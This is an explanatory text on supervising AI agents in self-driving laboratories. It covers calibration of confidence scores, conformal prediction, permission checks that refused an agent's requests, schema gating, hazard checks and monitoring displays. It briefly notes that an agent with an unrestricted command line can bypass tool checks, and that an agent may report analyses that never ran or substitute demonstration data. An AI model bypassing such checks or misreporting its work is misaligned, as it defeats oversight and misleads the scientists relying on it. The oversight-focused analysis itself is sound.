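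The method's main weakness is that it can detect only unfamiliarity the descriptors record, as the example also shows. The branched alcohol 2-methyl-2-hexanol boils more than 30°C lower than the straight-chain version, but it gets the same low leverage of 0.13 because both have seven carbons and nothing in the table represents branching. Leverage can also miss a gap in the middle of the data. If the chemist had trained only on very short and very long alcohols, a medium-length one would have the lowest leverage.

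Deep networks build their own internal descriptors, so this formula can't be applied to them directly. Users more often measure how similar an input is to the nearest training examples, for instance by the share of matching residues in two proteins. This measure is cruder, and someone still has to choose a cut-off.

### Conformal prediction

A domain check classes an input as familiar or unfamiliar without saying how large the error might be. Split conformal prediction supplies a range with a stated error rate, and it works with any predictor. For a model of solubility, with a 10% error allowance, the steps are:

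1. Train the model on one set of molecules, then freeze it.
2. Take 99 other molecules with measured solubilities. These are the calibration cases.
3. Predict each one and record the size of the error, ignoring its direction.
4. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take number (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.10) = 90. The 90th smallest error is the cut-off.
5. For each new molecule, report the prediction plus or minus the cut-off.

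If the 90th smallest error is 0.6 on the logarithmic scale that chemists use for solubility, and the model predicts −3.2 for a new molecule, the reported range is −3.8 to −2.6.

The reasoning behind the guarantee is short. If the new molecule comes from the same source as the 99 calibration cases, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of landing in the first 90 places, which puts the true value inside the range. This argument never assumes that the model is good. A bad model simply gets a range too wide to be useful. (When the calculation in step 4 gives a fraction, the user rounds up, so a 10% allowance needs at least nine calibration cases.)

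The method also works for categories. A model that labels molecules toxic or non-toxic can return every label it can't exclude at the chosen error rate. If it returns both, the user knows that the prediction is inconclusive at that rate.

The guarantee covers only the average over all new cases. Suppose nine-tenths of requests concern a familiar chemical family and the rest a rare one. If the ranges contain the true value 95% of the time for the familiar family and 45% of the time for the rare one, the average is 90% and the guarantee holds. Yet a chemist who works on the rare family gets ranges that miss the true value more often than they contain it. Calibrating each family separately fixes this if the laboratory has enough measurements of both.

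It also depends on the new cases resembling the calibration cases. The formal requirement, exchangeability, is that every ordering of the cases is equally probable. Data drift, such as a shift to another kind of molecule, can violate this requirement without any visible sign in the output.

### Why discovery strains the guarantee

Scientists usually use a discovery model to rank thousands of candidates and pick the best, which are rarely typical cases. This selection can invalidate the guarantee even if every candidate comes from the same population as the calibration cases.

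In a simple case, a model's prediction is the true value plus a random error, and the true values and the errors each have a standard deviation of one unit. A candidate can reach the top of the ranking because it is good or because its error happened to be large and positive, and usually both contribute. On average, a candidate predicted to be 3 units above the mean will be only 1.5 units above it. Conformal ranges that cover 90% of all candidates will cover only about 58% of those predicted at that level, and in nearly all the other cases the true value will fall below the range. Statisticians sometimes call this the optimiser's curse.

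The size of the effect depends on the model. A model that had learned to make less extreme predictions in proportion to its uncertainty wouldn't show this bias. But it would need training data similar to the top candidates, and in discovery such data are the most likely to be missing. Chawla, González-Montiel and colleagues (2026), in *Organic Chemistry as a Catalyst for AI Innovation*, note that most published reactions have yields of 0% to 70%. A chemist who wants a yield of 95% therefore needs predictions about outcomes that are rare in the model's training data.

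An optimiser makes this problem worse because it searches for candidates instead of picking from a fixed list. If the predictor wrongly gives some odd feature a high score, the search will tend to find that feature and exaggerate it. Ventura (2026) warns in *Artificial Intelligence for Therapeutic Peptide Discovery and Development* that AI-generated peptides (short chains of amino acids) can score well on the generator's own predictors but lose activity once chemists make them.

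In one study that Ventura reviews, researchers trained a model on 125 measured peptides that act on two hormone receptors, GCGR and GLP-1R, and used it to design 15 new ones. Several of the designs meant to activate both receptors were more potent than anything in the training data. The designs meant to activate only GCGR failed, and the training set had contained few examples of that kind. The model therefore extrapolated successfully only where it had plenty of similar training data. In another study, researchers used AlphaFold-based scores to design peptides to bind a target protein, but only some of the highly ranked candidates bound detectably. Ventura concludes that such scores help to enrich a list of candidates but don't replace a binding measurement.

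A self-driving laboratory has some protection here because it measures what it selects, and a disappointing result corrects the model for the next round. The laboratory can also reserve some of these measured top picks for calibration, so that the calibration set more closely resembles the candidates it will face. Neither remedy helps with candidates that the model rejects, since nobody measures them, or when the predicted quantity is a hazard. A search can select conditions because the model underestimates their danger, which is one reason to enforce safety limits separately from the model's predictions.

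### How well calibrated are current models?

A system is well calibrated when its confidence scores match how often it is right. This differs from ranking, which only requires correct outputs to score higher than incorrect ones. A score that is always 0.9 for correct structures and 0.8 for incorrect ones ranks perfectly but is poorly calibrated, because structures scored 0.8 are never correct, when a calibrated score would mean that 80% of them are.

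Sagadinov, Viliuga and Elofsson (2026), in *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*, examined ipTM, AlphaFold's score from 0 to 1 for how well it has placed the chains of a protein complex relative to each other. People often read ipTM as a probability, though it was not designed as one. The researchers counted how often predictions with a given score met three accepted standards of quality. They then applied isotonic regression, which replaces each score with the success rate observed at about that level and never reverses the order of two predictions.

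The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between the stated probability and the observed success rate. The antibody columns use a correction fitted to other antibody complexes. The last column uses a correction fitted to a general set of complexes and applied unchanged to 304 complexes from the AlphaFold database.

| Standard of quality | Antibodies, raw score | Antibodies, corrected | Database complexes, raw score | Database complexes, borrowed correction |
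|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 14.6 | 2.8 | 10.2 | 11.6 |
| Medium | 19.1 | 1.4 | 9.2 | 16.3 |
| High | 33.4 | 1.3 | 30.9 | 8.1 |

The correction works very well on the kind of complex it was fitted to. When applied to another kind, it made the probabilities worse at two of the three standards. Fitting it to about 30 complexes of the new kind with known structures was enough to improve on the raw score at those two standards, and fewer were enough at the strictest. A laboratory working on a new class of protein may not have 30 solved structures.

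A confidence score can also be better at ranking some kinds of cases than others. *Reliable Identification of Homodimers Using AlphaFold* examined how well AlphaFold's scores identify proteins that pair up. At a cut-off that only 1% of non-pairs passed, the scores identified 63% of true pairs made of two different proteins, but only 18% of homodimers, in which a protein pairs with a copy of itself. Recalibration can't fix this because it doesn't change the ranking.

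For ligands, confidence scores are only slightly better than chance at picking out a correct prediction. In *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*, Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including AlphaFold 3, using sets of 25 predictions per complex from each model. When a set contained both correct and incorrect predictions, choosing the one with the highest ipTM succeeded 60.4% of the time, compared with 58.6% for choosing at random. In about three-quarters of the sets, the predictions were all correct or all incorrect, so no method of choosing could have helped.

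The user then needs to know whether to trust the set of predictions. Broster and colleagues propose measuring how closely the 25 predictions agree. Their CORE score takes the distance from each predicted ligand position to its three nearest neighbours, caps each distance at 2 Å, divides by 2 Å, and subtracts the overall average from one. A score near one means that the model repeatedly produces similar answers. They tested the scores by measuring how often a correct top prediction scored higher than an incorrect one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. It happened 86.6% of the time with CORE and 75.7% with ipTM. CORE also did better than measures of similarity to the training data, including one that wouldn't be available in practice because it needs the experimental answer.

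Agreement among predictions still measures only consistency. When all 25 predictions fell into one tight cluster, about 7% of them were wrong on average. This may happen because the model has memorised a binding site and predicts it every time, as the failures that Masters and colleagues provoked suggest. A user with an unusual protein should probably run a domain check as well.

### Confidence stated in words

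AlphaFold's developers trained its confidence score, pLDDT, directly against measured errors. A language model that writes that it is "90% sure", by contrast, generates that number in the same way as the rest of its answer. Unless its developers have specifically trained it to state accurate probabilities, the number may reflect how people write about such questions more than how often the model gets them right.

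Mirza, Alampara and colleagues (2025) tested this for chemistry in *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities of large language models against the expertise of chemists*. On average, the best models outscored the best human chemists in the study, but the models also gave overconfident answers. Those models are now old, and newer ones may be better calibrated.

These results can't show that specialised predictors are better calibrated than language models, since the tasks are too different and a raw ipTM can be off by 33 points. A predictor's practical advantage is that it performs one task and gives a numerical score every time, so a laboratory can collect known cases, compare the scores with the outcomes and fit a correction. The laboratory could do the same for a language model's stated percentages on a fixed task, or ask the model the same question repeatedly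 and check whether the answers agree. But an agent working on an open-ended project makes many different judgements, often with no known answers to check them against, and a reader can't tell from a single "fairly confident" at the end which judgements are weak.

### Accept, test or refer

A confidence score affects the work only if someone has decided how to respond to each level of confidence. The three sensible responses are to accept the output, test it, or refer it to someone with the expertise to judge it.

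A laboratory with a calibrated probability p that an output is correct can decide largely by arithmetic whether to accept the output or test it. If a test would show conclusively whether the output is correct, it is worth doing whenever (1 − p) times the cost of acting on a wrong answer exceeds the cost of the test. Suppose a test costs £500 and a wrong answer would waste £10,000 of later work. The laboratory should accept the output without testing only if p is above 95%. If a wrong answer would waste only £1,000, the threshold falls to 50%.

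The same score can therefore justify different actions. Terwilliger and colleagues point out that an error of about 1 Å hardly matters when comparing distantly related proteins, which may differ by 2 or 3 Å anyway. A chemist designing a drug to fit a pocket needs more accuracy, and should test a structure that an evolutionary biologist could accept without testing. Because the acceptable error depends on the context of use, a published band such as "confident" can't serve as a threshold by itself.

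*Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold revolution* suggests testing a predicted structure by comparing repeated predictions, checking the structure for impossible bond geometry, and mutating residues that the prediction marks as important to see whether the protein behaves as expected. The first two tests need only computing time, but the mutation experiment is the only one that gives evidence independent of the model.

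Referral is for cases where the arithmetic doesn't apply, usually because p can't be trusted. The laboratory should refer an output if the input lies outside the applicability domain, if two signals conflict (such as a high ipTM for predictions that disagree with each other), or if a conformal method returns both "toxic" and "non-toxic" and no quick test is available. It should also refer any decision with an irreversible consequence, however high the score.

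Many existing rules have only two outcomes. Labcompare's *1.7 Million Protein Complexes Added to AlphaFold Database* reports that the database's partners predicted 30 million complexes and added 1.7 million high-confidence homodimers to the main collection. Another 18 million lower-confidence homodimers are available only as a list and a bulk download. This split is reasonable for a public resource, since nobody could review 18 million structures by hand. But a user who finds a complex in the main collection knows only that it passed a general cut-off, and still has to decide whether it is good enough for their experiment.

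A laboratory can check its thresholds by testing a small random sample of the outputs it would otherwise accept without testing. If it accepts only outputs with p above 95% and tests 60 of them, it should expect at most about three failures. Ten would be strong evidence that the calibration no longer holds, perhaps because the project has moved to a new kind of molecule. The sample has to be random because scientists tend to retest results that look odd, and the errors described above often looked normal.

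The referral threshold also has to suit the reviewers, who may stop examining cases closely if too many are harmless. Reviewers also need more than the score. If a referral includes the reason it was made, the most similar training examples and the spread of repeated predictions, a specialist can often tell within minutes whether the case is new or the model merely represents it badly.

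## Restricting what the system can do

Limiting the system's actions also makes supervision easier, because there are fewer things to look for. If an instrument accepts only five methods, the supervisor doesn't have to watch for others. The supervisor spends less time following individual actions, but has to decide whether the limits are sensible and confirm that the software enforces them.

### Four ways to limit actions

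- A bounded search space sets the variables that the system may change and the values it may try.
- A list of approved methods restricts how the system may make or measure a sample.
- A budget caps the number of runs, the amount of material or the money it may use.
- Scoped permissions determine which records, samples and instruments it can reach, and whether it can change them or only read them.

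Liu and colleagues' agent in Toronto worked under all four restrictions. It could run only the 28 wells (small sample containers) registered on one plate, using one locked measurement method. The researcher initially allowed it 20 injections, each measuring one sample. It couldn't open other people's projects, delete records, change the record of its own actions or approve its own campaign. Locking the method protected the instrument. It also protected the science, because the sizes of two signals can be compared only if the same method produced both.

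Such limits restrict how much can go wrong while nobody is watching. Twenty useless injections would waste five hours of instrument time at 15 minutes each, the figure the researchers later used in simulations. A supervisor can decide before going home whether that loss is acceptable. The limits don't prevent mistaken conclusions, since an agent can misread its data without breaking any of them.

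### The path of one request in the Toronto system

The Toronto system has three layers. The researcher works in a project room, a web page that shows the conversation, the campaign's status and the controls. The agent reads the records, interprets results and proposes the next measurement. Laboratory services check each proposal and operate the instrument, which the agent cannot access directly.

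Suppose the agent wants to measure well E4, which contains the highest dose of potassium permanganate. The request goes through these steps:

1. Software on the laboratory server checks that the request is complete, that the researcher has enabled the agent to act and that nobody has triggered the emergency stop. It also compares the well, the method and the remaining budget with the approved limits.
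2. The database service confirms that the sample exists and belongs to the researcher's project, then opens a measurement record.
3. A service on the instrument's own computer claims the instrument so that no other session can use it. It checks the method against its own approved list, and checks that the queue has space and the instrument is ready.
4. After submission, the software immediately asks for the instrument's status, in case the run failed to start.
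5. When the run finishes, a background program copies the data into the project room, updates the campaign's ledger and wakes the agent to choose the next well.

If a check fails, the agent gets an error message with the reason. The checks in step 3 run on a different computer from the agent, so they should still provide some protection if the agent's software has a fault.

During the physical campaign, the agent made 465 tool calls in the main project room, and the checks refused or deferred 12 of them.

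| Reason for refusal or deferral | Requests | What the check prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Agent not yet enabled to act | 1 | An injection before the researcher allowed it |
| Campaign already exists | 2 | A second set of limits on the same experiment |
| Another session had claimed the instrument | 2 | Competing submissions |
| Same call repeated | 3 | A runaway loop of resubmissions |
| Well already in the queue | 3 | Spending the budget twice on one well |
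| Instrument queue full | 1 | Exceeding the queue's 20 places |

The checks on the laboratory server stopped nine of these requests, and the instrument's computer stopped the three that involved a competing session or a full queue. The agent adjusted each time. For example, when it found that it wasn't yet enabled to act, it posted its request in the project room for the researcher.

Most of the refusals were for routine matters, and only one concerned the agent's authority to act. The agent never requested an unapproved method or tried to exceed its budget. The campaign therefore shows that the checks catch ordinary mistakes without a person's help, but it gives little evidence of how they would perform against an agent that repeatedly tried to exceed its limits.

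### How the budget changed, and what it changed

About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked the agent to measure every well and raised the injection limit from 20 to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went directly into the campaign record and bypassed the approval step. No harm resulted, because the researcher wanted the change and the campaign used exactly 20 injections. But how well a limit protects a laboratory depends on the procedure for changing it. People will need to change limits during real work, and if the official procedure doesn't allow it, they will find a way around it.

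The budget also excluded 11 single injections that the agent had made before the campaign's approval, though a supervisor might assume it included them.

The agent eventually measured every well in the physical campaign, so that campaign couldn't show how effectively it chooses wells when injections are limited. Liu and colleagues tested this by running the same agent on a simulated instrument that returned the stored data for each well the agent selected. They ran 23 simulated campaigns with budgets of 1 to 28 injections. With one or two injections, the agent never identified the best well. With four, it succeeded in two campaigns out of three, and with eight or more it always succeeded. It typically reached the best well at about the seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order.

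With 28 injections, enough for the whole plate, the agent instead worked through the wells in sequence and didn't reach the best one until the 21st injection. It had been prompted to minimise injections, so the size of the budget seems to have influenced it more than the written instruction did. This was a single run, but it suggests that a budget affects how an agent searches as well as when it must stop. A generous limit set as a precaution could slow the search for the best condition.

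The study covers one reaction, one plate, one instrument and one language model, Claude Opus 5. It also has no comparison with a fixed schedule or a conventional optimiser, either of which might have found the best well as quickly.

### Requests in a fixed format

Software can check a request automatically only if the request has a predictable form. A schema is a machine-readable description of that form. It lists the fields a request must contain, the type of each and sometimes the values allowed. *It's not the Language Model, it's the Tool* (Adamidis, Katrisioti and colleagues, 2026) describes an electron microscopy tool whose schema names the magnification field "mag_label". If a model sends "magnification" instead, the tool rejects the call before running anything. The rejection turns a small misunderstanding into a visible error, so the tool doesn't run on a guess about which field was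 meant.

A schema restricts an agent only if the agent cannot bypass it. *Talk Freely, Execute Strictly* (Strickland, Vijeta and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems that use schemas only to describe their tools from "schema-gated" systems, in which nothing can run without passing the schema check. An agent with a well-specified microscope tool and an unrestricted command line belongs to the first group, because it can write its own commands whenever the tool rejects a request.

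Strickland and colleagues also point out that checking each request separately can miss an error in the sequence. Suppose an agent loads a dataset of alloys, trains a model to predict their strength and then uses that model to find alloys with a long life at high temperature. Each request may be valid, but the model was never trained to predict how long an alloy lasts at high temperature. They would have the software check the complete plan, including what each step passes to the next, before the first step runs.

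Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz (2026), in *From Prompts to Protocols*, tested an agent that writes laboratory procedures and sends them to a checker. The checker verifies that the devices exist, that the steps have a possible order, and that the values have the right units and are within allowed ranges. It returns all the errors at once, and the agent corrects them and tries again. The agent can read the experimental database but not alter it, and needs the user's approval for any operation that changes something.

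In a simulated colour-mixing laboratory, 97% of 65 procedures needed no human correction. One of the two failed procedures called for mixing colours without first fetching a beaker. A format check finds only the errors it has rules for, and this one evidently had no rule that would catch the missing step, although a person reading the procedure would spot it at once.

The evidence for gating whole plans is weaker. Strickland and colleagues interviewed 18 industrial experts, who wanted both reproducible execution and the freedom to work through conversation. The researchers then had language models score 20 existing systems on both qualities, and only two systems scored at least 3.5 out of 5 on each. The models largely agreed on the scores, but they could still be wrong. Most of the researchers work for Intellegens, which sells AI software, and they recruited the experts from its customers.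 They haven't yet tested the system they propose, and say that doing so is the most urgent next step.

### Letting a tool do the calculation

A fixed format constrains what the model asks for. If the model also writes the analysis code, it may still use a different method each time. A deterministic tool avoids this by running a fixed procedure that gives the same result whenever the data and settings are the same. In the notation of Adamidis and colleagues:

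R = T(D, x)

The result comes from running a tool on the data with parameters that the model chooses. Once somebody has validated the tool, the user can check the parameters and the choice of tool without reading new code after every run.

Adamidis and colleagues built such a tool for a doctoral student who studies the light that semiconductor films emit. They asked her 30 questions about her procedure, and seven of her answers contradicted their first version of the tool. For example, that version required a fit quality of at least 0.95, but she accepted about 0.90 and judged by eye. She had developed these rules over four years and never written them down. The finished tool cut the time for an analysis from about two weeks to a few minutes.

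They then gave the same data and the same prompt to their own system and to three commercial models, which wrote their own code. Each system ran the analysis four times. One output was an exponent describing how quickly the emitted light grows with laser power.

| System | Valid runs | Exponent | Spread in measured intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic tool | 4 of 4 | 1.025 | Below 0.01% |
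| GPT-5.5 | 4 of 4 | 0.899 to 1.000 | 54.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 of 4 | 1.001 to 1.025 | 30.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | About 0.24 | Not applicable |

GPT-5.5 changed its method between runs, finding one emission peak in the first and two in the others. Gemini missed a necessary unit conversion in every run. Claude's exponents were close to the tool's, but in most runs it had analysed the wrong peak, which a scientist who compared only the final numbers would have had no reason to suspect.

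The comparison favours the tool because it encodes this student's method and handles this instrument's files, while the commercial models had to work out the procedure from a plain request. The test also used only one dataset. It supports the claim that a fixed tool repeats its method, but the tool would have repeated any mistake in the student's procedure too. Adamidis and colleagues' independent fit with different settings gave an exponent of 1.036, which agrees with the tool's value within its uncertainty. The laboratory still has to validate the tool, but it can do so once and repeat the tests when something changes.

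Developers have applied the same division of labour in several fields. *HEPTAPOD* (2025) describes an agent for high-energy physics whose software checks every input before a tool runs. *ChatSpatial* describes a system for analysing gene activity across a tissue, in which the model selects from tools that people have already validated. *From Research Question to Scientific Workflow* (2026) limits the model to interpreting the researcher's request, so that the same interpretation always produces the same workflow.

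A model using a fixed tool can still report an analysis that never ran. The brain-imaging system in *CyberNeuro* (2026) therefore checks afterwards that the expected files exist, that software can read them, and that the tool hasn't substituted demonstration data.

The Toronto agent combined the two approaches. It used deterministic tools to extract the peaks from its data, but it could also write and run Python in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer. The strict limits on its use of the instrument therefore didn't determine how it analyzed the data, and a chemist still needed to review its method.

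### Operational checks and hazard checks

The Toronto checks determine only whether a request is authorised, uses an approved method and arrives when the instrument is free, not whether the experiment is dangerous. If a researcher approved a plate that contained an explosive mixture, the software would measure it like any other. In the dye study, the agent proposed the reactions, but chemists reviewed the design and people prepared the plate, so they were responsible for spotting any hazard.

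A hazard check examines the experiment itself, most simply by using a list of prohibited substances. According to *Safe-SDL* (2026), a framework for the safety of self-driving laboratories, the chemistry agent ChemCrow compares requested compounds with lists of controlled chemicals and weapons precursors before it plans a synthesis. A list is quick and easy to inspect, but it can't cover new compounds or reagents that are dangerous only in combination.

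*Safe-SDL* proposes simulating each operation before running it. The software records the starting state and reserves the equipment, then predicts the whole course of the operation, because a reaction can overheat before reaching a safe final temperature. It allows the operation only if every predicted state stays within the safety limits. Afterwards, it checks that the real result matches the intended one.

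The paper illustrates this with an agent that proposed adding all of a catalyst at once. The simulation predicted a temperature spike to 300°C, more than the reactor could handle, so the software blocked the command. The agent then proposed adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, which the software allowed. An operational check could have approved the original command, since the catalyst, the reactor and the user might all have been authorised.

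A control barrier function adds a further layer while the experiment is running by limiting how quickly a system may approach a boundary. For example, if a reactor must stay below 80°C, the controller might allow the temperature to rise each minute by at most a tenth of the remaining gap. At 70°C it may rise by 1°C per minute, at 75°C by 0.5°C, and at 80°C not at all. The controller changes the agent's commands only when they exceed this limit. At 70°C, it would reduce a commanded rise of 3°C per minute to 1°C but leave one of 0.4°C unchanged. The method fails if the equipment can't enforce the limit, for instance if the reaction produces heat faster than the cooling system can remove it.

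Some processes are too fast or too violent for software alone to control safely. *Safe-SDL* gives the example of flash Joule heating, which can exceed 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds. In such cases, designers can limit the available energy. Pressure vessels also have rupture disks and relief valves that work even if every computer fails.

There is little evidence on how well hazard checks work in self-driving laboratories. *Safe-SDL* cites benchmarks in which language models often failed to recognise laboratory hazards, which is a good reason not to rely on the model's own judgement. But the catalyst case is a single illustration and doesn't show how many dangerous commands such a system would catch or how many safe ones it would block. The simulation also depends on knowing how the reaction produces heat, and *Safe-SDL* notes that new reactions need conservative assumptions until somebody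 has measured them.

The checks in Liu and colleagues' system don't address hazards. They suggest adding a hazard assessment before a researcher approves a campaign, perhaps by connecting the system to El Agente Seguro, a chemical-safety agent described in a June 2026 preprint, but they haven't tested the combination. They cite earlier work on safety, including the 2025 paper *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories*, so the problem is well known.

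### Safe Bayesian optimisation

When nobody can simulate a reaction reliably, a laboratory can learn its safe limits from cautious experiments. Many self-driving laboratories choose experiments by Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and gives a prediction, with an uncertainty, for every untried setting. The safe version also models a measured safety value, and runs an experiment only if:

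μ(x) − βσ(x) ≥ h

Here x is the proposed experiment, μ(x) is its predicted safety value, σ(x) is the standard deviation of that prediction, h is the lowest acceptable value, and β sets the degree of caution. The left-hand side is a pessimistic prediction of the safety value. If it is below h, the optimiser must reject the experiment, however promising it looks.

Suppose a laboratory adds a reagent to a reaction that gives off heat. Adding it faster saves time but makes the mixture hotter. The safety value is the margin between the peak temperature and the reactor's limit, and the laboratory requires a margin of at least 10°C, with β set to 2. Before any experiments, its chemists assume a margin of 20°C at every rate, with a standard deviation of 15°C. The pessimistic margin is then 20 − 2 × 15 = −10°C, so the rule forbids every rate. The laboratory therefore needs a starting rate already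 known to be safe. The chemists choose 2 millilitres per minute and measure a margin of 40°C.

The model assumes that similar rates give similar margins. In this example, the correlation between the margins at two rates that differ by d millilitres per minute is:

ρ = exp(−d²/32)

Ignoring measurement error, the prediction and its standard deviation are:

μ = 20 + ρ × (40 − 20)

σ = 15 × √(1 − ρ²)

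A rate of 6 millilitres per minute differs from the measured rate by 4, so ρ is 0.607. The predicted margin is about 32°C with a standard deviation of about 12°C, which leaves a pessimistic margin of 8°C. The rule forbids the experiment even though the most likely outcome is safe.

| Rate (ml per minute) | Predicted margin | Allowance for error (2σ) | Pessimistic margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
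| 4 | 38°C | 14°C | 24°C | Allow |
| 5 | 35°C | 20°C | 15°C | Allow |
| 6 | 32°C | 24°C | 8°C | Forbid |
| 8 | 26°C | 28°C | −2°C | Forbid |

The laboratory now tries 5 millilitres per minute and measures a margin of 28°C, which is less than predicted. Refitting the model with both results lowers the predicted margin at 6 millilitres per minute from 32°C to 24°C. But the uncertainty shrinks by more than the prediction does, so the pessimistic margin rises from 8°C to 19°C and the rule allows an experiment at that rate. The rule still forbids 8 millilitres per minute, where the pessimistic margin is only 2°C. In this way the permitted region expands from conditions that the laboratory has measured.

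The rule fails if the model is overconfident, and its decisions depend heavily on the assumed smoothness. If the chemists had assumed that margins stay similar over only half the distance, the rule would have forbidden all four rates after the same first measurement. If the reaction runs away abruptly above some rate, a smooth model fitted to slower rates may not predict it. The rule also protects only against the hazard that the laboratory measures, so a temperature model won't detect a toxic gas.

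Risk also accumulates over a campaign. If the uncertainties are accurate and the errors are normally distributed, an experiment exactly at the threshold has about a 2.3% chance of falling short of the required margin. Over 30 such experiments with independent errors, the chance of at least one shortfall is about 50%. Designers can raise β to lower this risk, but the search then expands more slowly. For these reasons, a laboratory should keep its fixed temperature limits and relief valves even when the optimiser follows a safety rule.

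### What tight limits can exclude

A limit that blocks bad experiments can also block good ones. Safe Bayesian optimisation may never reach the best conditions if a dangerous region separates them from the starting point. A human chemist might know another way to reach them, such as starting again with a different solvent.

A missed unexpected finding is harder to notice than a missed optimum, because nobody knows what to look for. In the Toronto study, the oxidants that used up the starting material without producing much dye must have turned most of it into something else. The campaign aimed to produce the most dye, and its limits ruled out new reactions and a second type of instrument. A chemist who wanted to know what had formed would probably have needed a different campaign. The agent could still report the odd result, and it did identify an impurity in some of the weakest wells, but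 it had few ways to investigate further.

Strickland and colleagues say the main drawback of their approach is limited coverage, because a gated system can run only what its tool library contains. This matters little in routine work, and one of their interviewees estimated that about three-quarters of formulation work recombines known ingredients with small variations. But the library is most likely to lack the necessary tool when a scientist at the frontier of a field needs to try something new. Adamidis and colleagues likewise see less benefit from fixed tools in exploratory work, when the researcher hasn't yet settled on a procedure.

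One solution is to apply different limits at different stages. An agent can explore stored data freely at little physical risk, provided that people treat the results as ideas to test. It can then work under tight limits when it uses the instrument or produces results for publication. Strickland and colleagues also suggest letting a language model draft new tools, which would have to pass the same automated checks as tools written by people. If a task requires something outside the agent's limits, the agent can submit an amendment, with reasons, for a person to approve. The Toronto interface lacked this option.

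None of these studies measures how many useful experiments the limits prevented. *Safe-SDL* proposes two measures that would help: the proportion of safe operations that the checks block, and the proportion of intended experiments that the system can carry out safely. A laboratory could begin by reading its log of refused requests. In Toronto, all 12 refusals concerned timing, duplication or permission, and none blocked a new scientific idea. That is mildly reassuring, but an agent that has information about its limits may never propose the experiments they exclude, so the log would not show them.

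## Monitoring a run, approving steps and stopping it

An agent can stay within every limit and still do poor work, so someone has to monitor the run while there is time to change it. How well that person can monitor it depends largely on what the screen shows.

### What to show during a run

Agent interfaces tend to display whatever is easiest to display. According to Passi and Singh, standard features include plan previews, panes that show the current step, and views of the material the model is working from. Builders can also easily add a scrolling log of the agent's exchanges with its tools. The log records that the agent called a tool and received a table, but it doesn't mark where the agent kept a wrong value from it. A supervisor has to find that point among many routine lines while the agent adds more.

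Passi and Singh would start from the failures that a user needs to recognise, and show the few signals that reveal them. Ryo, from the computational biology laboratory, showed them how he does this when an agent labels a fly's leg movements as stance or swing. He checks the agent's steps with simple line plots.

One plot shows the positions of the left and right front legs over two seconds, in blue and red. A walking fly's front legs alternate, so one trace should rise as the other falls. If the traces rise and fall together, something has already gone wrong, and there is no point in labelling anything until someone finds the cause.

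Another plot shows the leg's speed, with a dotted line at the cut-off of 20 millimetres per second and shading over the periods when the fly is walking. Ryo can see whether the labels fall inside the shaded periods and whether the agent smoothed the signal, because a raw signal is spiky and would make the labels flicker between stance and swing. A trained classifier could use more information, such as the fly's posture and the neighbouring frames, but he couldn't check its rule against a line on a graph.

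These plots don't reveal the one-frame shift that can occur between Python and MATLAB, because the legs still alternate and the shading is still in roughly the right place. Suppose, as a plausible example, that the camera records 150 frames per second and each leg takes ten steps per second. A two-second plot covers 300 frames, so the error shifts the labels by 1/300 of the plot's width, which is too little to notice. But each step lasts only 15 frames, and the shift mislabels one frame when the foot lands and another when it lifts, so about 13% of the labels are wrong.

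Catching this error requires a different cue, such as the video frame the agent identified as the foot's landing, shown beside the frames before and after it. In general, a cue covers only the failures that people anticipated when they chose it. The fly plots are also one researcher's way of checking a test task, and nobody has measured their detection rate as a monitoring system.

Laboratories with robots face the same choice about what to display. Yellowstone Public Radio's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026) describes the automated laboratory of Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston, where a large screen shows a colour-coded schedule of the experiments and each robot's tasks. The schedule helps staff spot a stalled robot, but it doesn't show whether a robot that is on time has the wrong liquid in its pipette. A scientist would also want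 data from the experiment itself, such as the reading from a reference sample on each plate.

### What people did in two recent laboratories

AutoDNA, built at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, makes, copies and reads DNA. Its developers described it in a preprint, *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), and then in *Nature* in November 2026. A user types a goal in plain language. Six agents built on language models divide the work, which includes searching the literature, planning the procedure, tracking reagents, writing code for the instruments and running it.

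In its longest test, AutoDNA stored data in DNA and read it back correctly. According to the preprint, the test took 162.9 hours and used 25 instruments and 9,365 equipment steps, and the only human work was replenishing the reagents. 中村 (2026), in *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか*, gives 11,382 equipment operations for the version in *Nature* and notes that people also maintain the equipment.

The preprint also describes how AutoDNA improved a method for building DNA strands one unit at a time. The agents chose between two washing buffers, added a surfactant and raised the concentrations of the enzyme, a cobalt salt and the DNA building blocks, which brought the yield above 98%. When they tried to shorten the reaction, the yield fell and they stopped. Nobody had told the agents which variables to change. Wu, Wang and colleagues consider this a strength because agents may find variables that experts overlook,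 but it also means nobody approved a search space beforehand. The planning agent does discard procedures that need reagents the laboratory doesn't have, so whoever stocks the reagents limits the search, perhaps without realising it.

Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden made more of the decisions themselves when studying brewer's yeast. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn*, they defined the scientific scope and the safety boundaries. Their software searched about 60,000 recorded relationships in yeast biology for logical rules, and the researchers combined these rules with measurements of the cells' chemistry to produce 1,933 hypotheses about 16 amino acids. They then selected hypotheses about five of these amino acids to test. A language model helped design the experiments and translated them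 into instructions for the robots.

| Task | AutoDNA | Chalmers yeast laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | User | Researchers |
| Choosing what to test | Agents | Software proposed, researchers selected |
| Writing instrument instructions | Agents | Language model |
| Moving samples between instruments | Robot arms and pipettes | People |
| Restocking supplies | People | People |

The Chalmers system wrongly predicted that arginine would rescue yeast from lithium stress. It also predicted that glutamate would protect yeast from formic acid by a particular mechanism, which the results didn't support. After the researchers fed the measurements from the formic acid experiment back into the software, it suggested a related compound, aminoadipate, which improved growth in formic acid by about 7% for each additional millimole per litre.

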